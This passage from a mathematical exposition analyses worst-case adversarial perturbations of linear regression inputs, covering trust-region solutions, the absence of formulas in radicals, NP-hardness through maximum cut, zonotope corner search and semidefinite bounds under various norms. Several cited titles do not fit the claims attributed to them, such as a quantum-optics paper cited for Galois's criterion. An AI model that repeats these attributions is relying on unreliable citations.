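where the sum runs over the directions with sᵢ < s₁, v is a unit vector in a most-stretched direction, and α makes the total length ε. If two or more directions share the largest singular value, v can be any unit combination of them, and there are infinitely many worst perturbations. There is still no duality gap, because g now reaches its lowest value at the end of its range, λ = s₁².

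Moré and Sorensen call this situation the hard case, referring to numerical difficulties rather than NP-hardness. These difficulties also arise when the residual is only nearly degenerate. For r = (0.01, 1), the solution is λ ≈ 4.021 and δ ≈ (0.944, 0.331). Since δ₁ equals 0.02/(λ − 4), an error of 0.001 in λ changes δ₁ by about 5%. For r = (−0.01, 1), the worst perturbation is about (−0.944, 0.331). This small change in the residual reverses the larger component of the perturbation but leaves the worst-case loss at about 5.37.

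### What "no closed form" means here

Multiplying the equation for λ by its denominators turns it into a polynomial equation. Directions with equal singular values share a denominator, and directions with sᵢ = 0 or cᵢ = 0 drop out. The degree is therefore at most 2k, where k is the number of distinct non-zero singular values. The correct λ is the largest real root, except in the degenerate case.

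For k = 1 the equation is quadratic, and the worst perturbation points along Θᵀr. This covers every one-output model, as well as a weight matrix that stretches all directions equally. For k = 2 the equation has degree four. In the example it is

λ⁴ − 10λ³ + 28λ² − 24λ − 4 = 0

Every equation of degree four can be solved in radicals, meaning by a formula built from the coefficients with arithmetic and nested roots. The worst-case perturbation for a two-output model therefore has a closed form even in the strict sense, but the formula is long and has little practical advantage over a numerical search.

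Polynomials of degree five or higher may have no solution in radicals. Galois attached to every polynomial a group of symmetries among its roots. *Quantum-advantage resource of a two-mode Gaussian state* (2026) states his criterion that the roots can be expressed in radicals if and only if this group is solvable, meaning that it can be built up from a chain of commutative pieces. The group of all permutations of n objects, Sₙ, is not solvable for n ≥ 5.

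A three-output example is enough to rule out a general formula. Let Θ = diag(3, 2, 1), r = (1, 1, 1) and ε = 1. Then λ is a root of

λ⁶ − 28λ⁵ + 280λ⁴ − 1248λ³ + 2399λ² − 1512λ − 468 = 0

Factoring the polynomial modulo primes can identify its Galois group, a method that *Complexity and Approximation of the Fuzzy K-Means Problem* (2015) used to show that a clustering problem has no solution in radicals. This polynomial does not factor over the rational numbers. It splits into factors of degrees 1, 2 and 3 modulo 7, and into factors of degrees 1, 1 and 4 modulo 13. Together these facts show that the Galois group is S₆, so λ has no expression in radicals. Neither do the entries of δ, since simple arithmetic on any of them would recover λ. The problem is still easy to solve numerically, with λ ≈ 12.109 and a worst-case loss of about 18.59.

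Therefore, no formula in radicals can cover all models with three outputs. The same is true for more than three outputs, because adding outputs with small weights and zero residuals to the example leaves the equation for λ unchanged. When there are three distinct singular values, a theorem of Hilbert extends this conclusion to almost all rational data. With more than three, one would expect the typical Galois group to be S₂ₖ, but the example does not prove this.

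*Algebraic Degree of Polynomial Optimization* (2008) shows that a generic quadratic problem in n variables with one active quadratic constraint has algebraic degree 2n, which agrees with the count here when all n singular values are distinct and non-zero. The degree alone would not have shown whether the problem can be solved in radicals, because some problems of high degree can be. For example, *A Galois-Theoretic Complexity Measure for Solving Systems of Algebraic Equations* (2025) describes a nearest-point problem on a certain surface of revolution that has degree 8 and a solution in radicals.

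### Algorithm 1 and its cost

Zhang and colleagues turn the optimality conditions into a procedure, their Algorithm 1. They define the residual as target minus prediction, so their signs differ from those used here. With one correction, explained below, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of Θ.
2. For each example, compute the parts cᵢ of the residual.
3. If the example is degenerate, set λ = s₁² and use the formula for the degenerate case.
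4. Otherwise, find λ numerically from the one-variable equation.
5. Combine the values zᵢ = sᵢcᵢ/(λ − sᵢ²) into δ = Σ zᵢvᵢ.

The correction is to the test for degeneracy. The printed test checks only whether the directions with sᵢ < s₁ would leave part of the limit unused at λ = s₁², and not whether the residual has a part along the most-stretched directions. For Θ = diag(2, 1), r = (1, 1) and ε = 1, it compares 1/9 with 1 and wrongly treats the example as degenerate. The algorithm then returns δ = (±0.943, 0.333), with either sign allowed. The maximum loss is about 10.20, but the positive sign gives about 10.10 and the negative sign only about 2.56. Moré and Sorensen state the missing condition. If the residual has a part along the most-stretched directions, the one-variable equation has a solution, and the algorithm should search for it.

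The search is fast because the left side of the equation decreases steadily. Zhang and colleagues show that λ lies between s₁² and s₁² + s₁‖r‖/ε, which is 4 to about 6.83 in the example. Bisection halves this interval at every step and finds λ to within one millionth in 22 steps. The formula Zhang and colleagues print for the number of steps divides by s₁ where it should multiply. The term for the largest singular value cannot exceed ε² on its own, so λ is also at least s₁² + s₁|c₁|/ε, which raises the lower end of the interval to 6 in the example.

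Newton's method, which follows the tangent of a function to its zero, needs even fewer steps if we first rewrite the equation. Moré and Sorensen apply it to 1/ε − 1/‖δ(λ)‖, where δ(λ) is the perturbation for a trial value of λ. This function is almost a straight line, so its tangent reaches zero close to where the function does. Starting from λ = 6, one step gives 6.04054, while the exact value is about 6.04056.

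The decomposition is the slowest part. For a model with m outputs and d inputs, where m is at most d, its running time grows as m²d. But it depends only on the weights, so the algorithm can use the same decomposition for all the examples in a training batch and needs a new one only after the weights change. For each example, computing the cᵢ takes about m² operations, each step of the search takes about m, and assembling δ takes about md, roughly as many as making the prediction. Zhang and colleagues point out that semidefinite programming would also solve the inner maximisation, but it would require solving a separate problem for every example.

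For a single residual and a large matrix, avoiding the decomposition can take less computation. Moré and Sorensen solve a linear system for each trial value of λ, and in the hard case they add an approximate most-stretched direction to the result. Their program averaged 1.6 iterations per call in their tests, which did not require high accuracy. Adversarial training involves one weight matrix and many residuals, so it is usually faster to compute the decomposition once and reuse it.

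## Several outputs with a limit on each input feature make the exact problem NP-hard

Under the maximum norm (p = ∞), the allowed perturbations form a box. The singular value decomposition no longer splits the problem, because the singular directions are usually not parallel to the sides of the box. A worst perturbation still lies at one of the 2ᵈ corners, so the adversary only has to choose a sign for each feature. But with several outputs, the better sign for one feature can depend on the signs of all the others.

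### A false peak

Take Θ = [[2, −2], [1, 1]], r = (0, 1) and ε = 1. The loss is

4(δ₁ − δ₂)² + (1 + δ₁ + δ₂)²

At the unperturbed input the gradient is (2, 2), so raising either feature increases the loss. Raising both to their limits gives the corner (1, 1), where the loss is 9. The gradient there is (6, 6), so a small decrease in either feature reduces the loss, and the corner is a strict local maximum. But the loss at the corner (1, −1) is 17. Along the edge from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the loss first falls from 9 to 7.2 and exceeds 9 only once δ₂ is below −0.2.

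With a smaller limit, the gradient would have given the right answer. Write G = ΘᵀΘ, whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the inner product of columns i and j of the weight matrix. Moving feature i from −ε to ε, with the other features fixed, changes the loss by

4ε[(Θᵀr)ᵢ + Σ Gᵢⱼδⱼ], where the sum runs over j ≠ i

If, for every feature i, |(Θᵀr)ᵢ| is at least ε times the sum of |Gᵢⱼ| over the other features j, those features cannot reverse the sign of the bracket, and the signs of Θᵀr give a worst corner. In the example, Θᵀr = (1, 1) and G₁₂ = −3, so the condition holds for ε up to 1/3. Beyond that, (ε, −ε) increases the error more than (ε, ε). The problem is therefore easy when the limit is small compared with the residual, and also when the columns of Θ are perpendicular, because Gᵢⱼ is zero whenever i ≠ j. When the residual is zero, only the interactions between features matter.

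### Maximum cut as a regression problem

The maximum cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. It is NP-hard, and any instance of it can be rewritten as a search for the worst perturbation of a regression model's inputs.

The model has one input for each vertex and one output for each edge. The row of Θ for an edge between vertices i and j has 1 in column i, −1 in column j and 0 elsewhere, so Θ is the edge-vertex incidence matrix of the graph. Let r = 0 and ε = 1. The perturbation changes the output for this edge by δᵢ − δⱼ, so the loss is the sum of (δᵢ − δⱼ)² over all edges.

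At a corner of the box every δᵢ is 1 or −1, and these signs divide the vertices into two groups. An edge inside a group contributes 0 to the loss, and an edge between the groups contributes 2² = 4. Every division of the vertices corresponds to a corner, and some corner attains the maximum over the whole box. Therefore

worst-case loss = 4 × maximum cut

Writing down the matrix takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the worst-case loss would also solve maximum cut. The problem is therefore NP-hard. Estimating the worst-case loss to within less than 2 is also NP-hard, because the losses at the corners are multiples of 4 and such an estimate would determine the size of the maximum cut.

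For a triangle, the matrix is Θ = [[1, −1, 0], [0, 1, −1], [1, 0, −1]]. Putting one vertex on its own cuts two edges, and no division cuts all three. The corner (1, −1, 1) gives Θδ = (2, −2, 0) and a loss of 8, which is four times the number of edges cut. The loss is zero at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), and 8 at the other six corners.

Comparing a corner with its neighbours does not always find the largest loss, although it would have escaped the false peak above. For example, a graph can consist of two squares, one above the other, with a vertical edge joining each lower vertex to the one above it. If the signs alternate around each square and vertically joined vertices have the same sign, the eight edges of the squares are cut but the four vertical edges are not, giving a loss of 32. Changing the sign of any one vertex uncuts two edges and cuts only one, so every neighbouring corner has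 a lower loss. But reversing all the signs in one square cuts all twelve edges and gives a loss of 48.

The proof still works if the residual is not zero. Adding an output with zero weights and a residual of 1 adds 1 to the loss at every corner, so the problem stays just as hard. The proof also works without the incidence matrix's property that the loss does not change in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Adding one output for each feature, with a small weight on that feature alone, makes the loss change in this direction and adds the same constant to the loss at every corner.

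Optimisation researchers knew of this hardness well before 2015. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems*, Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos (2002) showed that it is NP-hard to check whether a fixed solution satisfies a quadratic constraint for every value of uncertain data in a box. This check includes, as a special case, maximising ‖Dy‖² over a cube for an arbitrary invertible matrix D, which is the adversary's problem when the residual is zero. Lyu and colleagues were therefore right that an exact solution appears to be hard for models with many outputs and a separate limit on each feature.

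### A few outputs make the problem polynomial

The reduction uses one output for each edge, so the number of outputs grows with the graph. If the number of outputs m stays fixed while the number of features d grows, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The loss depends on δ only through y = Θδ. As δ ranges over the box, y fills a flat-sided convex set in m dimensions, called a zonotope. The loss ‖r + y‖² is convex in y, so it is largest at a corner of the zonotope. Each of these is the image of a corner of the box, but most corners of the box land inside the zonotope, where the adversary can ignore them. Stinson, Gleich and Constantine (2016), in *A randomized algorithm for enumerating zonotope vertices*, quote a theorem of Ferrez, Fukuda and Liebling that the zonotope has at most

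2 · Σ C(d − 1, i) corners, where i runs from 0 to m − 1

and exactly this many when the columns of Θ are in general position. Here C(d − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from d − 1.

For one output this gives 2 corners, the two ends of the interval in the one-output argument. For two outputs it gives 2d corners, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. For three outputs it gives 613,874 for the same image. For ten outputs, one for each digit, it gives about 6 × 10²⁰, which is far below 2⁷⁸⁴ but still too many to check.

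To find the corners, choose a direction z in the output space. The corner farthest in that direction comes from setting each δᵢ to ε times the sign of the inner product of z with column i of Θ. With two outputs, z can turn through a full circle, and a sign changes only when z becomes perpendicular to a column. Suppose the false-peak model gains a third feature that raises only the second output, so that its columns are (2, 1), (−2, 1) and (0, 1). Turning z clockwise from (0, 1) visits six corners:

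| Perturbation | Θδ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 3) | 16 |
| (1, −1, 1) | (4, 1) | 20 |
| (1, −1, −1) | (4, −1) | 16 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | (0, −3) | 4 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | (−4, −1) | 16 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | (−4, 1) | 20 |

Each row differs from the previous one in a single sign. The search skips the box corners (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), whose images (0, 1) and (0, −1) lie inside the hexagon. The worst-case loss is 20.

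In *The Rank-Collapse Principle for Quadratic Optimization*, Soltanalian and Mousavi (2026) timed this sweep on problems with a zero residual, where half a turn is enough because opposite corners have equal losses. The sweep took a median of 0.115 seconds for 750,000 features, whereas checking every corner took 2.68 seconds for only 24. Most of the sweep's computation is sorting the angles at which the signs change.

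The number of corners depends on the rank of Θ, which is the number of non-zero singular values and can be much smaller than the number of outputs. If a model has a hundred outputs but rank two, its zonotope is flat and has at most 2d corners. *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* (Hladík, Černý and Rada, 2019) proves more generally that any quadratic function can be maximised over a box in polynomial time when the rank of its matrix is fixed, even if the function curves downwards in some directions and has a linear term. In regression, the linear term comes from a non-zero residual. Earlier work by Allemand and co-authors and by Ferrez and co-authors had assumed a convex function without a linear term. With a linear term, the 2019 method solves on the order of d²ᵏ⁺¹ linear programs for rank k, so the corner count is the better guide for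 regression.

Many weight matrices have full rank but only a few large singular values. Soltanalian and Mousavi use this when the residual is zero. They keep the k largest singular values, find the worst-case loss of the simplified model exactly, and add dε²sₖ₊₁², where sₖ₊₁ is the largest singular value left out. This gives an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The best corner found in the process, evaluated with the full matrix, gives a lower bound. If the bounds are too far apart, one can increase k and repeat the calculation.

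A low rank helps here because the adversary maximises a convex function. By contrast, bringing the error of a one-output model as close to zero as possible is NP-hard when every feature must change by exactly ε. This problem includes deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is itself NP-hard. Soltanalian and Mousavi use the same splitting problem to show the limit of their method.

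The difficulty also depends on the signs of the interactions. If all the weights are non-negative, so is every Gᵢⱼ, and the interaction terms increase the loss when features move in the same direction. Finding the worst corner is then a minimum cut problem, which can be solved quickly for any residual. In the maximum cut reduction, by contrast, no two features have a positive Gᵢⱼ.

### A semidefinite upper bound

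When a model has too many outputs for the corner search, a semidefinite relaxation still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss in polynomial time. The first step is to remove the linear term. Write δ = εx, where each entry of x is 1 or −1, and let an extra sign x₀ multiply the residual:

‖x₀r + εΘx‖²

If x₀ = 1, this is the original loss. If x₀ = −1, reversing all the signs, including that of x₀, makes x₀ = 1 without changing the length. The maximum over d + 1 signs therefore equals the original maximum over d signs. Ben-Tal and colleagues handle linear terms in the same way.

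Let B be the matrix with r as its first column and the columns of εΘ after it, and let Q = BᵀB. The loss is then the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of indices, so it depends only on the products Xᵢⱼ = xᵢxⱼ. The matrix X of these products has ones on its diagonal, is positive semidefinite (vᵀXv is never negative, whatever the vector v) and has rank one. Of these conditions, only the last is non-convex. Dropping it leaves a convex problem:

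maximise Σ QᵢⱼXᵢⱼ over positive semidefinite matrices X with Xᵢᵢ = 1

Standard methods solve such semidefinite programs to any desired precision. Every choice of signs still gives an allowed X, so the optimum is at least the worst-case loss.

Geometrically, the relaxation replaces each sign xᵢ with a unit vector uᵢ and each product xᵢxⱼ with the inner product of uᵢ and uⱼ. Signs correspond to vectors that all lie along one line, but the relaxation also allows vectors in other directions.

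For the triangle, the relaxed loss is the sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the three edges, which equals 9 − ‖u₁ + u₂ + u₃‖². It is largest when the vectors point 120 degrees apart and so add up to zero. The relaxation then gives 9, while the worst-case loss is 8. In the false-peak model with two features, the relaxation gives 17⅓ and the worst-case loss is 17.

With one output, the relaxation is exact. The relaxed loss is the squared length of ru₀ + εΣwᵢuᵢ, which by the triangle inequality is at most (|r| + ε‖w‖₁)², the value of the exact formula.

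### Rounding the vectors back to signs

To get a perturbation as well as a bound, we draw a random vector g with independent normal entries and set xᵢ to the sign of the inner product of uᵢ and g. Geometrically, a random hyperplane through the origin splits the space in two, and vectors on opposite sides get opposite signs. If x₀ is −1, we reverse all the signs. For the triangle, almost every such hyperplane separates one vector from the other two, so the rounding gives a loss of 8.

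In the false-peak model, the vectors for the two features point about 161 degrees apart, and u₀ lies halfway between them. A random cut separates the two feature vectors with probability 161/180, or about 89%, and then gives a loss of 17. Otherwise, it gives the false peak. Drawing several random cuts and keeping the best result makes the false peak a less likely outcome.

The average loss after rounding has a general lower bound. If the angle between uᵢ and uⱼ is θ, the two signs differ with probability θ/π. The average of xᵢxⱼ is therefore 1 − 2θ/π, which equals (2/π) arcsin(Xᵢⱼ). It follows that

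average loss = (2/π) Σ Qᵢⱼ arcsin(Xᵢⱼ)

The remaining step, as *Convex Optimization* (2014) explains it, is to show that replacing arcsin(Xᵢⱼ) by Xᵢⱼ cannot increase the sum. The series for arcsin(t) − t is t³/6 + 3t⁵/40 + …, and all its coefficients are positive. Raising every entry of a positive semidefinite matrix to the same whole power gives another positive semidefinite matrix, so the matrix of differences arcsin(Xᵢⱼ) − Xᵢⱼ is positive semidefinite. Since Q is too, the sum of the products of their entries cannot be negative. The average loss is therefore at least 2/π times the relaxation's optimum, and at least one choice of signs does as well as the average:

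(2/π) × relaxation ≤ worst-case loss ≤ relaxation

Yurii Nesterov proved this result in 1998. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of his work, warns against misreading the constant. Rounding gives on average at least 2/π (63.66%) of the relaxation's value, and the relaxation exceeds the true maximum by at most π/2 − 1 (57.08%). The second percentage does not measure the quality of the rounded solution.

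Another weakness for adversarial training is that the guarantee applies to the total loss, including the loss present before the perturbation. If the unperturbed loss is 100 and the worst-case loss is 120, the guaranteed average is only about 76, which is less than the adversary would get by leaving the input alone. The guarantee is more informative when the perturbation causes most of the loss.

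The relaxation is often tighter than the worst-case bound of π/2 ≈ 1.571 guarantees. *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem* (2021) gives smaller bounds when the relaxation's solution has low rank. For rank two, as in the two examples above, the ratio is at most π²/8 ≈ 1.234, and the triangle's actual ratio is 9/8 = 1.125. Weight matrices that come from graphs also have a better guarantee, because the same rounding achieves at least 0.878 of the relaxation's value for maximum cut.

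### Why no fast algorithm is likely to do better

For general weight matrices, 2/π is the best constant that any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee unless P = NP. Most published results concern the length ‖Θδ‖ instead of its square, so their constants must be squared to apply here. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (2014) proves that it is NP-hard to guarantee more than √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 of the largest length. A polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed more than 2/π of the largest squared length would also guarantee more than √(2/π) of the largest length, which is impossible unless P = NP.

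*Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) expresses the same limit as a ratio above one. The hardness factor is 1/(γ_{p*}γ_q), where γ_s is the s-norm of a standard normal variable and p* is the dual exponent of p. For a box and a Euclidean length, p* = 1 and q = 2, so γ₁ = √(2/π) and γ₂ = 1. The factor is therefore √(π/2) for the length and π/2 for the squared loss.

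Bhattiprolu and colleagues also report a hardness factor of π/2 for the ∞→1 norm of a matrix. This factor needs no squaring when the matrix is Q = ΘᵀΘ, because the norm is then the largest value of xᵀQx over the cube, which is already a squared length.

Ben-Tal and colleagues also prove a bound of π/2 for box uncertainty, which can cause a similar confusion. Their constant multiplies the size of the box, so if the relaxation rejects a solution, that solution fails for some perturbation in a box π/2 times as large.

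| Work | Quantity compared | Constant | Equivalent for the squared loss when r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to Look Inside the Black Box* | squared loss | 2/π | 2/π ≈ 0.637 |
| *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* | length ‖Θδ‖ | √(2/π) | 2/π ≈ 0.637 |
| Bhattiprolu and colleagues | length ‖Θδ‖ | √(π/2) | π/2 ≈ 1.571 |
| Ben-Tal and colleagues | size of the box | π/2 | π²/4 ≈ 2.467 |

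Earlier versions of the hardness result were weaker. According to *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011), the assumption P ≠ NP had until then ruled out only ratios below 17/16. Khot and Naor had obtained π/2, but only by assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved statement about how hard certain constraint puzzles are to approximate. For maximum cut itself, the gap remains open. Ghosh (2025), in *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies*, still gives 17/16 as the general NP-hardness factor, and the 0.878 algorithm is known to be optimal only under that conjecture.

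### Classifiers with quadratic features

The guarantee of 2/π also depends on the loss being convex in δ. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, studied a harder problem. Their classifiers predict the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the input, and the adversary tries to change that sign with a perturbation in the box. The polynomial may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so it need not be convex. Deciding whether a regression loss can exceed a given value is a special case.

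Their relaxation again uses a unit vector u₀ to absorb the linear term. Each feature i gets a vector uᵢ of length at most ε, because the best perturbation of a non-convex polynomial may lie inside the box. If the relaxation shows that the polynomial keeps its sign, no perturbation within the limit can change the prediction. Otherwise, the algorithm rounds the vectors to real numbers instead of signs. It changes feature i by the inner product of uᵢ and u₀, plus a normal random number whose size depends on the part of uᵢ perpendicular to u₀. The average value of the polynomial then equals the relaxation's optimum. But normal random numbers have no upper limit, and the largest of the d changes can be of order ε√(log d).

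Awasthi and colleagues therefore allow a larger perturbation instead of accepting a smaller loss. With high probability, their algorithm either finds a perturbation with maximum norm at most Cε√(log d), for some constant C, that changes the prediction, or proves that no perturbation within ε changes it. The extra factor of C√(log d) is unnecessary for linear classifiers.

Awasthi and colleagues call their hardness result nearly matching. For quadratic polynomials without squared terms, a factor of γ on the limit corresponds to a factor of γ² on the value. The best known polynomial-time algorithm approximates the maximum value within a factor of order log d. The known hardness result rules out only a factor of (log d)ᶜ for some constant c > 0, which may be less than 1, and it assumes slightly more than P ≠ NP. They extend this hardness to training by constructing data sets on which any robust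 quadratic classifier must closely resemble a given polynomial, so finding such a classifier would reveal the polynomial's approximate maximum.

They also tested a version of the relaxation on small neural networks for MNIST with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, although it has no comparable guarantee there. They trained one of the networks to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and compared their attack with projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly follows the gradient and returns to the box. Their attack succeeded on 297 of 300 images on which the gradient attack had succeeded, and on 244 of 800 on which it had failed. The failure of a local search was therefore weak evidence that an image was safe. Each semidefinite program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer of the time, so they tested only samples of the images.

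### Exact solvers

Checking every corner is practical only for small models, because each extra feature doubles the time. At the speed that Soltanalian and Mousavi measured, a model with 50 features would take almost six years to check.

Branch and bound can avoid most of this work. It fixes the sign of one feature's perturbation at a time, computes an upper bound on the loss in each resulting branch, and discards any branch whose bound is no larger than the largest loss found so far. In the false-peak model, the relaxation's first bound is 17⅓, which does not quite prove that 17 is the maximum. Fixing δ₁ at either 1 or −1 lowers the bound to 17, so a single split completes the proof. No split is necessary for the triangle. Its losses at the corners are multiples of 4, so a bound of 9 means that none can exceed 8.

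Mixed-integer programming solvers also use branch and bound, but usually with linear bounds, which are faster to compute and often weaker. The solvers replace each product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable yᵢⱼ and add linear inequalities that relate it to xᵢ and xⱼ. For the triangle, the basic inequalities allow every xᵢ to be 0 and every yᵢⱼ to be −1, which gives a bound of 12. But at least two of the three signs must be equal, so y₁₂ + y₁₃ + y₂₃ must be at least −1. Adding this inequality lowers the bound to 8, the exact answer.

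Every set of three signs gives four such inequalities. An MNIST image with a non-zero residual has about 320 million of them, so a solver would have to add only those that its current solution violates.

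## Other norms, and which of them are easy

Under the 1-norm, several outputs cause no difficulty. The ball has only 2d corners, and at each corner the adversary spends the whole limit on one feature. The residual then becomes r + εΘⱼ or r − εΘⱼ, where Θⱼ is column j of the weight matrix. A convex loss is largest at a corner, so computing it for every column and both signs gives the exact worst case. For the squared loss the result is a formula:

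max over ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε of ‖r + Θδ‖² = ‖r‖² + maxⱼ (2ε|Θⱼᵀr| + ε²‖Θⱼ‖²)

In the earlier example with Θ = diag(2, 1), r = (1, 1) and ε = 1, perturbing the first input adds 4 + 4 = 8 to the loss and perturbing the second adds 2 + 1 = 3. The worst-case loss is therefore 2 + 8 = 10, and the adversary reaches it by changing only the first input. Under the Euclidean norm it was about 10.20, because the adversary could also change the second input a little while barely reducing the change to the first.

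The column lengths depend only on the weights, so once they are known, finding the worst perturbation for each example takes about as long as a prediction. Clipping features to their valid ranges can make the problem harder. If ε is large enough for every feature to reach the end of its range at once, the 1-norm limit has no effect and the allowed perturbations form a box. Maximising the squared loss over a box is NP-hard.

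### Counting only the largest error

Suppose the loss is the largest absolute error among the outputs. Write wₖ for the weights of output k, which form row k of Θ. The adversary now maximises twice, over perturbations and over outputs, and the order does not matter. Taking the perturbation first leaves m one-output problems, each with the exact formula:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of maxₖ |rₖ + wₖᵀδ| = maxₖ (|rₖ| + ε‖wₖ‖*)

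This holds for any input norm, including the maximum norm. In the false-peak model, the weights are (2, −2) and (1, 1), the residuals are 0 and 1, and each feature can change by at most 1. The first output's error can reach 4 and the second's can reach 3, so the largest possible error is 4, reached at δ = (1, −1). The adversary never has to trade one output's error against another's, and that trade-off is what makes the squared loss hard to maximize.

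The same m numbers also bound the squared loss. It is at least the square of the largest number, here 16, and at most the sum of their squares, here 16 + 9 = 25. The true value in this example is 17. The upper bound is never more than m times the lower bound.

### The norm of the weight matrix

When the residual is zero, the adversary maximises the norm of Θδ. If the p-norm of δ is at most ε and the loss is the q-norm of the error, the largest possible loss is ε‖Θ‖ₚ→q, where ‖Θ‖ₚ→q is the largest q-norm of Θv over all vectors v with p-norm at most 1. For the squared loss, q is 2 and the largest possible loss is (ε‖Θ‖ₚ→₂)².

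Computing this norm is a special case of the regression problem, so the regression problem is at least as hard. An algorithm that approximately maximizes ‖Θδ‖ also approximately solves the regression problem, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. Suppose it finds a δ for which ‖Θδ‖ is within a factor c of the largest possible value. By the triangle inequality, either δ or −δ gives an error at least as long as both ‖r‖ and ‖Θδ‖. No perturbation can produce an error longer than ‖r‖ + ε‖Θ‖ₚ→q, which is at most 1 + c times the length of that error.

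The problem also has a second form. The q-norm of a vector is its largest inner product with any vector u whose q\*-norm is one, where q\* is the dual exponent of q. Exchanging the two maximisations gives

max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ‖r + Θδ‖_q = max over ‖u‖_q\* = 1 of (uᵀr + ε‖Θᵀu‖ₚ\*)

For a fixed u, the right side is the worst case of a one-output model with weights Θᵀu and residual uᵀr. The adversary can therefore search over combinations of outputs instead of perturbations. With two outputs and the squared loss, u lies on a circle. Trying 160 evenly spaced directions on half of the circle, and their opposites, gives at least 99% of the largest error length for any input norm and any number of features. The number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of outputs.

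At r = 0 the identity becomes ‖Θ‖ₚ→q = ‖Θᵀ‖_q\*→ₚ\*. It turns the search over columns for p = 1 into the search over rows for q = ∞. *Estimating the Matrix p→q Norm* (Guth, Maldague and Urschel, 2023) lists these two cases and p = q = 2 as the only ones that can be computed efficiently for every matrix.

### Which pairs are easy to approximate

The factors below are ratios of lengths, so they must be squared for the squared loss. As before, γₛ is the s-norm of a standard normal variable. Here n is the larger dimension of the matrix, and m is the number of outputs.

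| Limit p and loss q | Exact computation | Best known factor | Hardness of approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1, or q = ∞ | formula | 1 | none |
| p = q = 2 | largest singular value | 1 | none |
| p > 2 = q, or p = 2 > q | NP-hard | 1/(γₚ\*γ_q) | the same factor |
| p > 2 > q | NP-hard | 1.145/(γₚ\*γ_q) or better | 1/(γₚ\*γ_q) |
| both above 2 with q finite, or both below 2 with p > 1 | NP-hard | a power of n, at worst about n^0.172 | 2^((log n)^c) for every c < 1 |
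| 1 < p < 2 = q | NP-hard for p = 4/3 | m^(1/4 − 1/(2p\*)) for even p\* | no constant factor for p = 4/3, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP |
| 1 < p < 2 < q < ∞ | no fast algorithm known | a power of n, at worst about n^0.172 | no NP-hardness known for constant factors |

The cases split at 2 because of the semidefinite relaxation. Its matrix entry Xᵢᵢ stands for δᵢ², so the limit on the p-norm becomes a limit on the sum of the terms Xᵢᵢ^(p/2). This condition is convex when p ≥ 2 but not when p < 2, because the power p/2 is then less than one. By duality, the loss norm requires q ≤ 2, so the relaxation works when p ≥ 2 ≥ q.

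In *Approximating Operator Norms via Generalized Krivine Rounding*, Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) turn the relaxation's vectors into a perturbation. They transform the vectors, project them onto a random direction, and treat the resulting numbers as the weights of a one-output model. They then take the worst perturbation for that model. Under the maximum norm, this means taking the signs of the weights, as in the rounding described earlier. Ghosh states the guarantee as 1/(γₚ\*γ_q) times a constant of about 1.144, so the algorithm's factor is at most about 14.5% above the hardness factor.

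If p or q equals 2, an algorithm that Bhattiprolu and colleagues credit to Daureen Steinberg's 2005 thesis achieves an approximation factor that matches their hardness result. For the squared loss and p = 4, this factor is about 1.149 for the length and 1.32 for the loss. As p grows, the factor for the loss rises towards π/2, its value for the maximum norm. Maximising the squared loss exactly is thus NP-hard for p above 2, but the best factor a fast algorithm can guarantee is known when the residual is zero.

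### When 2 lies outside the range

The hardness in the fifth row grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n. It never applies to the squared loss, where q is 2. It does apply if the loss adds up the fourth powers of the errors and each feature has its own limit.

In *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010), Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan prove this for p ≥ q. They start with p = q and derive a small constant gap from maximum cut. Then they take the tensor product of the matrix with itself, which is a larger matrix containing all products of pairs of entries. Its norm is the square of the original norm, so a gap of 1.1 becomes 1.21, and repeating the step raises it to 1.46 and beyond. A further construction extends the result to p > q.

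The usual reductions are hard to apply when p < q because the adversary gains by concentrating the perturbation on a few features, and such a perturbation contains almost no information about the puzzle that the reduction encodes. Bhattiprolu and colleagues avoid this by starting from the squared loss with p above 2, which is already hard to approximate. They multiply the outputs by a large random matrix B chosen so that ‖By‖_q is nearly proportional to ‖y‖₂ for every y. This turns the squared loss into a q-norm while preserving the approximation gap, which they then enlarge with tensor products. The method does not work at p = 2, because the squared-loss problem then only requires the largest singular value, which is easy to compute.

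These results assume that some NP problems cannot be solved in slightly more than polynomial time. For p < q, the general result needs this to hold for randomised algorithms too. The results also concern matrices whose size grows without limit. For any p and q, the perturbation that maximises the largest single error causes a q-norm error within a factor of m^(1/q) of the maximum, where m is the number of outputs. With ten outputs and q = 4, that factor is 1.78.

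### Squared loss with an input norm between 1 and 2

For p strictly between 1 and 2, the ball lies between the diamond and the Euclidean ball. The problem can be solved exactly for the diamond by checking its corners and for the Euclidean ball by singular value decomposition, but neither method works for the balls between them. By duality, ‖Θ‖ₚ→₂ equals ‖Θᵀ‖₂→ₚ\* with p\* above 2, so the problem is among the less understood pairs, where p is below q and 2 is in the range between them. For example, p = 4/3 corresponds to the 2→4 norm, which researchers have studied for its links to graph theory and quantum information.

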